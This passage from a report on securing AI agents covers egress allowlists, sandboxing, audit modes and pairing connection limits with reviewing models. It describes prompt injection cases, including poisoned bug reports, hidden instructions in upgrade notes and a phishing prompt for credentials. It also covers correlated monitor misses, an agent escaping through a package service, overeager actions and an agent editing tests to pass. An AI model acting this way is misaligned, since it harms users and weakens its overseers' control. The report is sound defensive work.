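
These numbers are invented. A research agent can often find the same fact elsewhere, but its answer then depends on which sites happen to be on the list, and the manager may not notice that the cheapest supplier is missing.

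Instead of limiting a research agent's web access, a company can withhold private data from it. This removes one element of Willison's lethal trifecta, so an attacker who injects instructions has little to steal. It doesn't work if the research needs confidential material, such as the price the company now pays.

### Why lists grow

Administrators hear many more reasons to add entries to a list of permitted connections than to remove them. When a rule blocks a legitimate task, somebody notices at once and asks for an exception, but excess access goes unnoticed until an attacker or a misbehaving agent uses it.

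The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance gives a hypothetical example of an organisation that sets up an agent to handle purchasing, with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction". The organisation checks those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker later compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits all of the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. In an August 2026 blog post, NIST noted that people who manage access have always struggled to put least privilege into practice, and that newer authorisation systems don't automatically solve the problem of overly broad access.

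Old allowlist entries also become riskier. For example, a supplier might let its domain lapse and a stranger might register it. The Australian guidance recommends regularly verifying the tools on an allowlist and revoking extra rights as soon as a sub-task ends. A company could apply the same idea to destinations by giving each entry an owner and an expiry date, and using the proxy's logs to find entries that no agent has used for months. This takes staff time, but it creates a routine reason to remove entries.

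Strict limits also block legitimate work, even when they are well maintained. In Singh and Srinivasa's experiment, a sandbox with no network stopped every harmless task that needed one, and CaMeL's policies more than halved the number of Slack tasks it completed. A company under pressure to finish work may loosen or turn off a strict limit, so a slightly weaker one that stays in place may protect it better.

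### Fewer interruptions

With the sandbox on, Claude Code asks for permission only when a command needs something outside set folders and approved sites. Anthropic reports that this reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use.

The remaining prompts might also get more attention, because many sessions would end before approval fatigue became severe. Nobody has tested this directly.

The 84% figure counts prompts among Anthropic's own staff, not the time they saved or the harmful actions the sandbox prevented. A company with a shorter list of approved sites would presumably see more prompts. Reducing prompts this way is also safe only if the sandbox restricts both file and network access. Anthropic points out that an agent with open network access could send out the user's login keys, and one with unrestricted file access could easily escape the sandbox and reach the network.

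### Lost visibility

Stronger isolation can make a product less reliable. The first version of Claude Cowork ran entirely inside a virtual machine, so any failure during the machine's startup made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the agent loop outside the machine and kept only code execution inside, so that Claude could still respond and help with the problem. The company says this had little effect on security because the virtual machine still restricts the code that the agent runs.

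Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. Inside it, they had been harder to audit, broke when the machine was updated, and could not work with other programs on the computer, such as databases. Anthropic now treats them like other software a user might install, and leaves administrators to decide which to allow. This seems a larger concession than moving the agent loop, because the servers' code now runs on the user's computer without the virtual machine to isolate it.

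The virtual machine caused a different problem for companies' security teams. Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on staff computers to watch for signs of an attack. This software could detect that Cowork's virtual machine was running, but not what happened inside it, because the isolation that contained Claude also blocked the company's monitoring.

Anthropic's mitigation lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which can help a company reconstruct a theft but not interrupt one. Anthropic admits that this is not the same as live monitoring. The Australian guidance recommends both isolating agents and monitoring their behaviour in real time, so a company that used this version of Cowork would have met the first recommendation in a way that kept it from meeting the second. Designers can reduce the conflict by recording activity at the boundary,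 where each connection passes through the proxy, or by putting a monitor inside the virtual machine. Anthropic advises others building something similar to plan for this conversation early.

### From audit to enforcement

Turning on a new rule without a trial can break work that depends on a forgotten service. Microsoft Foundry therefore offers two modes for its egress policies. Audit mode lets an administrator observe an agent's calls, and Enforced mode blocks the ones that the policy denies. For the invoice agent, Imam describes roughly this process:

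1. The administrator lists the finance and vendor services, sets the default action to "deny" and leaves the policy in Audit mode.
2. The agent does its normal work in a test project while the administrator observes where it connects.
3. The administrator corrects the list and switches the policy to Enforced.
4. The administrator tests one call that should succeed and one that should fail.

The company learns only which destinations the agent uses during the audit. If one run in 100 uses a particular tax service, an audit of 100 runs has about a 37% chance of missing it (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The company would then discover that the service was blocked when a real task failed.

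An audit can also record connections that the agent should never have made. InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out* (2026) describes a session in which a Qwen model, running on someone's own computer, was supposed to fetch a documentation page but instead tried web addresses on Alibaba's cloud storage 16 times. Nobody outside Alibaba knows why the model produces these addresses, though some users suspect they are left over from its training. An administrator who approved everything in the audit log would add that storage service to the list, so someone has to decide whether each destination belongs there.

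### Rules that fail without warning

A rule that blocks nothing can look as if it works perfectly, because it doesn't prompt the complaints that soon follow when a rule blocks too much. InsiderLLM tested several ways of cutting off an agent's network access on Linux and found two that failed silently. One configuration was supposed to block the network but let everything through. The other, a firewall rule meant only for the agent, also disrupted the connections of every other user of the computer.

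Commercial products have similar problems. Convective's *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?* (2026) reports that GitHub released a tool in September to check the settings companies use to manage its Copilot assistant, because badly formed or unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced". Turbot's *Azure > AI Foundry > Account > Outbound Network Access* explains that when an administrator switches a Microsoft Azure AI Foundry account from a list of approved domains to unrestricted access, the old list stays in place but has no effect. Someone who later reads the configuration could easily think the list still applies.

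The early bug in Anthropic's sandbox package was of the same kind. Miggo's *CVE-2025-66479* traces it to a line of code that turned the network restriction off when the list of allowed domains was empty. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry in a Spanish public database of security flaws, gives the bug a low severity score of 1.8. A company that installs only urgent fixes might have skipped this one, even though the bug disabled the strictest setting.

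Asking an agent to break a rule isn't a reliable test of a restriction, because the model may refuse whether or not the restriction works. In *Five Questions, Five Drills*, Wiggers (2026) built an insurance claims agent on Foundry and asked it to open a salary file it had no permission to read. The model declined. Wiggers then tried to read the file directly, without the model, and the storage service's refusal showed that the permission worked.

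Wiggers also withdrew the agent's access during a run. Six more reads succeeded in the 60 seconds before refusals began. This delay was normal, as Microsoft's documentation warns that such changes can take up to 10 minutes. A company that needs to stop an agent immediately therefore needs a control that checks every request as it happens. Wiggers put one in the gateway between the agent and its model, where an operator can add the agent to a list of disabled agents.

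A company should repeat these tests after each update, because a new version of the agent, the sandbox or the policy format can change what the rule does.

### Who should decide

| Who decides | What they know best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor, through default settings | How the product works | Doesn't know the customer's data or tasks |
| Administrator | Which systems and data the company must protect | May not know what today's task needs |
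| User | The current task | May tire of requests or be unable to judge them |

Vendors' defaults apply when nobody chooses a setting, and they vary widely. Codex starts with network access off. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which helps run cloud systems, starts with all outbound traffic allowed, according to Microsoft's *Configure network controls*. This is the least protective setting, and Microsoft recommends it only for development, testing and work that isn't sensitive. For production systems that need control over outbound traffic, Microsoft recommends routing the traffic through the customer's own network and firewall, but customers have to change the default themselves.

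Anthropic argues that whether administrators or users set restrictions should depend on the typical user's ability to judge a request. Claude Code can ask its users to judge requests because most are developers who understand shell commands. Cowork's users often can't read them, so Anthropic thinks administrators should set a boundary that is always on and has no exceptions. Corporate administrators can also restrict which folders users may share with Cowork.

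The distinction is sensible, but developers probably review commands less carefully than it implies. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands even though they were doing coding work, so knowing what a command does is not enough if people stop reading. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupt the agent more. They seem to prefer watching the whole task to judging each step. A reasonable compromise would let developers approve new destinations within limits set by an administrator, which would always exclude the company's most sensitive systems.

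Sometimes a person who shouldn't control an agent's settings can change them. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before a Claude Code user had agreed to anything. In one case, Claude Code loaded settings from a downloaded project before asking whether the user trusted the project, so its author could run commands on the user's computer. Anthropic now delays loading those settings until the user has agreed.

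### Official guidance

On 1 May, CISA (2026) and its Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand partners announced joint guidance on AI agents. It tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to expand their access in stages. It also says that system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. Many current uses go well beyond these limits. For instance, a coding assistant with access to a company's private source code is handling sensitive material.

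The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend human approval for actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, and give outbound network connections as one example. Requiring approval for every connection would bring back the many prompts that Anthropic's sandbox reduced. Approval works better for new destinations, which an administrator can approve once and review later.

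NIST is working on the narrower problem of how companies can identify agents, authorise their actions and trace those actions to the people who delegated them. The draft by Booth and colleagues covers agents inside an organisation and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST has since started a series of blog posts on the subject, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October. It plans to produce a practice guide with examples built from commercial products.

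None of this advice is binding. The joint guidance describes itself as general material, and NIST's paper leaves each organisation responsible for assessing its own risks. The White House's 2022 zero-trust memo did give federal agencies specific goals and a deadline, but it did not apply to private companies. A company can make the advice binding on its own staff through settings that users cannot change, and on its suppliers through contracts. Without such requirements, it may be hard to tell whether anyone has followed the advice, as happened with CISA's recommendation to segment networks.

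## How can connection limits and content review be combined?

A company can apply both a connection limit and a reviewer to the same action, so that the action does harm only if both fail. How much protection this adds depends on whether they fail on the same actions. Fixed rules and a reviewing model tend to miss different things, while two reviewing models often miss the same ones. The combination also works better when the result of one control affects the other, for example when a refused connection triggers a closer review of the agent's recent activity.

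### Which control covers which harm

In this table, network limits are egress filtering and segmentation, and tool permissions include the rights attached to the agent's credentials.

| Harm | Network limits | Tool permissions | Content review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent to an unknown host | Prevent it, because the host is not on the list | Miss it if code that the agent runs opens its own connection | May detect it if the command shows the destination |
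| Data sent through a permitted service | Miss it, because the hostname is allowed | Prevent it if they fix the account and the recipient | May detect it by judging whether the content belongs there |
| A destructive but authorised action | Miss it, because it needs no forbidden connection | Miss it, because the rules allow it | May detect it by comparing the action with the request |
| Spread to other systems | Prevent it, unless permitted connections form a chain | Reduce it, because narrow credentials open fewer systems | May detect unusual requests, sometimes too late |
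| A harmful instruction from the user | Prevent it if it needs a blocked destination | Prevent it if no user may authorise the action | Often misses it, because the user seems to consent |
| Deceptive or faulty output | Miss it | Miss it | May detect it if the reviewer understands the work |

Credentials are especially important in the row on spread. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha, 2026), lists tokens with overly broad permissions as the typical precondition for moving from one cloud service to another.

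A control can stop an attack that it can't detect. Chu argues that a control at one layer of an agent system can't detect an attack confined to another layer, and a proxy that checks hostnames can't recognise a hidden instruction in a web page. But if that instruction tells the agent to send a file to an unlisted host, the proxy still blocks the connection.

### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose a reviewer checks every harmful action that the coding assistant proposes and misses 17% of them, Anthropic's figure for overeager actions. Suppose also that the company's connection limits would let 5% of harmful actions succeed. The 5% is an assumption. Nobody has measured the real figure, and it would differ between companies.

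An action does harm only if its path is open and the reviewer misses it:

P(harm) = P(open) × P(missed, given open)

- If the two failures are independent, the reviewer misses 17% of the actions with an open path, as it does of all others: 0.05 × 0.17 = 0.85%.
- If the reviewer misses every action with an open path: 0.05 × 1 = 5%.

Out of 1,000 harmful actions, eight or nine get through in one case and 50 in the other. In the second case, the reviewer still blocks 830 actions and looks effective, but the connection limits would have stopped all of them anyway.

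Connection limits and content review fail together when both depend on the same thing. An action that the rules allow, such as an upload from Claude Cowork to Anthropic's own service, often looks ordinary to a reviewer too. If the tool permissions and the review are both based on the user's request, a harmful prompt that an employee pastes in can pass both. If one proxy enforces the allowlist and also supplies the reviewer's view of the traffic, a single bug can disable both controls. Attackers who know both controls will also look for actions that neither stops.

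Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested controls on 560 dangerous actions that should be blocked and measured how often the controls missed the same ones. One control was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in an action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
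| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

When one of these judges missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time. Judges from different companies missed the same actions about as often as judges from the same company. A second reviewing model therefore adds much less protection than its own score suggests.

The result for rules and a judge only loosely supports the 0.85% estimate. Yang's rules check an action's text, so they resemble tool permissions more than egress filters. Yang found no correlation between the rules and the judges, but the data were too limited to establish independence, and no attacker adapted to the controls. The rules also missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a set about cloud systems, which they were not written to cover. Every control missed most cases in another team's collection of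 risky shell commands, and the rules' and judges' results overlapped more there.

Improving one layer may not improve the combination. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the miss rate of the rules alone fell by a fifth, but three judges combined with the rules caught no more than before, because the judges were already catching those actions. In the 5% case above, cutting the reviewer's misses from 17% to 10% would prevent no further harm if the proxy already refuses all the additional actions the reviewer catches. A company should measure its reviewer on the actions that its limits allow.

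Anyone measuring a reviewer's miss rate also has to decide how to count actions that the reviewer refers to a person. One of Yang's judges referred actions often. It missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if every referral counted as a stop, and 9.8% if none did. Where staff approve nearly every referral, 9.8% is more realistic.

### When one control informs the other

When the sandbox in Codex blocks a network request, the agent can ask for an exception, and a second agent decides in the user's place whether to allow it, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. The reviewing agent sees the conversation, the relevant tool results and the exact request, but not the first agent's hidden reasoning. If the reviewer refuses three requests in a row, or ten of the last 50, Codex stops the turn.

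*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the workload with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review. An automated reviewer approved all but seven of the other 720. In tests with synthetic cases, it caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections meant to run outside code or send data out.

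Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. With the reviewer, Codex stopped to ask only three times. However, the reviewer can let requests through the boundary, and for those requests the connection limit is only as strong as the reviewer's judgement. The reviewer also never sees damage that the agent does inside the sandbox.

A company could instead treat the refusal as a warning and keep the connection closed while a reviewer reads the whole session. In OpenAI's July incident, the outbound controls refused one agent's direct connection shortly before the agent got out through the package service. Pausing the agent at the refusal would have given staff a chance to step in. But many refusals have innocent causes, such as a program that ignores the proxy settings. If a reviewer sees too many mundane requests, OpenAI advises customers to fix the boundary first, so that common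 safe work no longer triggers a review.

What an agent reads can also change what it can reach. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of a stranger who files an issue in a public GitHub repository, asking for information from a private one. The runtime uses labels that record where data came from, and once the agent has read both untrusted and private material, the runtime withdraws its right to post in public. An agent that has read only one of the two can carry on unaided. GitHub's command-line coding agent supports this experimentally for selected tools.

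Withdrawing too much access makes the agent less useful. Daniel Vaughan (2026) reports that a simple version of this rule reduced models' task completion by 28–42% in a benchmark for a permission system called APPA. To let the main agent keep its access, a sub-agent can read the untrusted page and return a few facts. Anthropic warns that this creates a new opening for injection if the main agent trusts the sub-agent's answer more than it would trust the page.

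Review can also concentrate on the few permitted channels that accept free text. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a service that runs coding agents as automated jobs. The agent can read the repository but not write to it. It can only propose issues, comments and code changes, which wait in a buffer until the agent has finished. Software then checks that the owner allows each kind of change, enforces limits such as three code submissions per run, and removes secrets and unwanted links.

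A model also looks for injected instructions, leaked secrets and malicious code, according to GitHub's *Threat Detection*. A separate job with write permission publishes the changes only if the model finds none of these. If the check breaks down, nothing is published. The checking model is by default the same model that did the work, which looks like a poor choice given how often Yang's judges missed the same actions. Owners can add conventional scanners, which are more likely to fail on different cases.

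With this arrangement, a reviewer judges a handful of finished items instead of hundreds of commands. It suits only agents whose work can wait for review, and the connection limits still have to contain whatever the agent does before it finishes.

### Inspecting results before the model reads them

Claude Code and Claude Cowork send tool calls through proxies that can inspect the results before the model reads them, so a filter can flag an injected instruction before the agent acts on it. Anthropic says a small, fast model can do the inspection. Inspection adds delay and misses some attacks, but Anthropic prefers it to relying on logs.

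Suppose the coding assistant follows instructions in a poisoned bug report and pastes private code into a public comment. The log shows that the assistant used its own credential to post a comment on a permitted site and that the site accepted it, which is the same entry a helpful comment would leave. The bug report caused the leak, but the assistant may have read it 40 calls earlier, and a log that lists only calls doesn't include its text.

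Chu cites a test of several agent frameworks in which all of them lost at least 30% of the evidence needed to trace causes. GitHub's service keeps records at the firewall, at the proxy for model traffic and at the gateway for tools, so an investigator can reconstruct the route across all three. A company could also store the tool results themselves, but it would have to protect them because they may contain secrets.

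Filters that judge text have to keep up with attackers who reword their instructions or split them across several fields. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* therefore adds a rule based on who wrote an item and who has vetted it, and the agent never sees items that fail the rule. The text still needs scanning, because the rule can't help when a trusted colleague passes on hostile text, as Anthropic's staff did when they shared the phishing prompt on Slack.

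An injection can also outlast the session if the agent saves it in its memory or in a project's instruction file, because the runtime then reloads it at every start. Anthropic expects that startup checks will need to become more common.

### A configuration for the coding assistant

Microsoft suggests assuming that whatever an agent can do for its user, it can also do by mistake or for an attacker. The company can apply this assumption to the coding assistant's work on the payment module.

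| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Credentials | The sandbox holds no keys. A proxy outside it adds one credential for the company's repository and one that can only read the test server. Both expire with the session. |
| Files | The assistant can edit the payment module and a scratch folder. It can read the rest of the repository, including the tests, but not the developer's home folder. |
| Packages and documentation | Before the session, a separate job copies the new library and its upgrade notes into a read-only folder. |
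| Network | The proxy allows three things: the model provider, with this session's token only; the task's branch of the repository; and the test server. It refuses everything else without asking the developer. |
| Tool rules | The assistant can propose one code submission and three comments on the company's private bug tracker. It has no tool for posting in public or releasing code. |
| Incoming text | A filter scans the notes, the package files and every tool result before the model reads them. |
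| After untrusted reading | Once the model has read outside text, the runtime withdraws the comment tool. |
| Review during work | A reviewing model checks shell commands against the developer's request. If the proxy refuses a connection, the session pauses and a stronger model reads all of it. |
| Review of the result | A secret scanner and a reviewing model check the submission. If either fails to run, nothing leaves the buffer. |
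| Human approval | A developer who didn't write the request reads the code. Only an administrator can add a destination. |
| Logs | The proxy, the tool gateway and the reviewer each keep records outside the sandbox, including the source of every tool result. |

Several products already include parts of the configuration above. According to NVIDIA's *How do I stop an autonomous AI agent from making arbitrary outbound network connections?*, rules in NemoClaw can specify the host, port, calling program, HTTP method and path. For its own staff's use of Codex, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. The configuration above is stricter because this task has predictable needs. It also requires preparation, because if the separate job omits a package, the assistant has to stop until somebody supplies it.

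### Two attacks and an honest mistake

In the first attack, the upgrade notes contain a hidden instruction to send a configuration file to an outside address. Suppose the filter misses the instruction and the assistant follows it.

1. The assistant runs a script that tries to contact the address. The proxy refuses, because the address is not on the list.
2. The session pauses, and the stronger reviewer reads it from the beginning. It now has a specific event to explain, which should make the hidden sentence easier to find.
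3. If the instruction had named the bug tracker instead, the assistant could not have posted there, because it lost the comment tool when it read the notes.
4. If the assistant had put the file's contents in its code submission, the limits would have allowed that. The scanner and the reviewers might catch it. If they don't, the contents stay in a private repository that only staff can read.

The outsider gets nothing in any of these cases, even if no reviewer recognises the attack.

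The second attack repeats Anthropic's phishing exercise, with a pasted prompt that tells the assistant to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The reviewing model may allow this because the user asked for it. But the credentials are in the home folder, which the assistant can't read from inside the sandbox. The proxy would also refuse the address, and the employee can't approve it.

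The configuration is weaker when a user pastes in a prompt that would have the assistant remove a fraud check from the payment module. The limits allow the edit, and the prompt reaches the reviewing model as an instruction from the user. The remaining safeguard is the developer who reads the code, so that developer should not be the person who made the request.

The honest mistake involves no attacker. The old library took amounts in dollars, and the new one takes them in cents. The assistant converts the amounts for payments but overlooks refunds, so a customer owed $20 would get 20 cents. Network limits and tool rules don't apply to this error.

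The rule that makes tests read-only does help indirectly. If a test covers refunds, it will fail, and the assistant can't make it pass by changing the expected amount. Without such a test, the error reaches customers unless a reviewer notices it. The company could add a trial release with a few small refunds, which would probably do more against this kind of mistake than any further restriction on the assistant.

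### Contain first, or review first?

Anthropic advises designers to contain an agent through its environment first and then steer the model's behaviour. This is good advice for the coding assistant because the company can list nearly everything the task needs. Connection limits stopped both attacks, which the reviewers were assumed to have missed.

OpenAI's experience is a reason not to rely on containment alone. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustration with approval requests led some Codex users to switch to full access, which removes the sandbox's restrictions. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python". A reviewer that keeps these users inside a sandbox may protect them better than a stricter boundary that they turn off.

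The case for putting review first is stronger when nobody can narrow an agent's connections. An email assistant has to read messages from strangers, search its user's correspondence and write to people no administrator could list in advance. Assume that 60% of its possible harmful actions have an open path and that the reviewer misses 17%. If the two layers are independent, 10.2% of harmful actions would get through (0.60 × 0.17), and in the worst case 17% would. Halving the reviewer's misses would reduce the 10.2% to 5.1%, while closing a tenth of the open paths would reduce it only to about 9.2%. In that case, the company should spend most of its effort on the reviewer.

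Anthropic accepts that the model's own defences and auto mode have to do more where the environment can't be restricted. The July 2026 injection tests of Claude Code suggest that they can. Willison would "love to believe" that Anthropic has solved prompt injection for Claude. But the attacks in those tests were optimised against an older model, so the results are weak grounds for leaving every connection open.

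Some limits are possible even for the email assistant. The company can cap the number of messages per hour, delay sending so that the user can cancel, and keep payroll files out of the assistant's reach. The agent also must not be able to bypass the reviewer, as in the design by Tran and colleagues. Even a company that puts review first therefore has to limit the assistant's connections so that it can send messages only through the reviewer.
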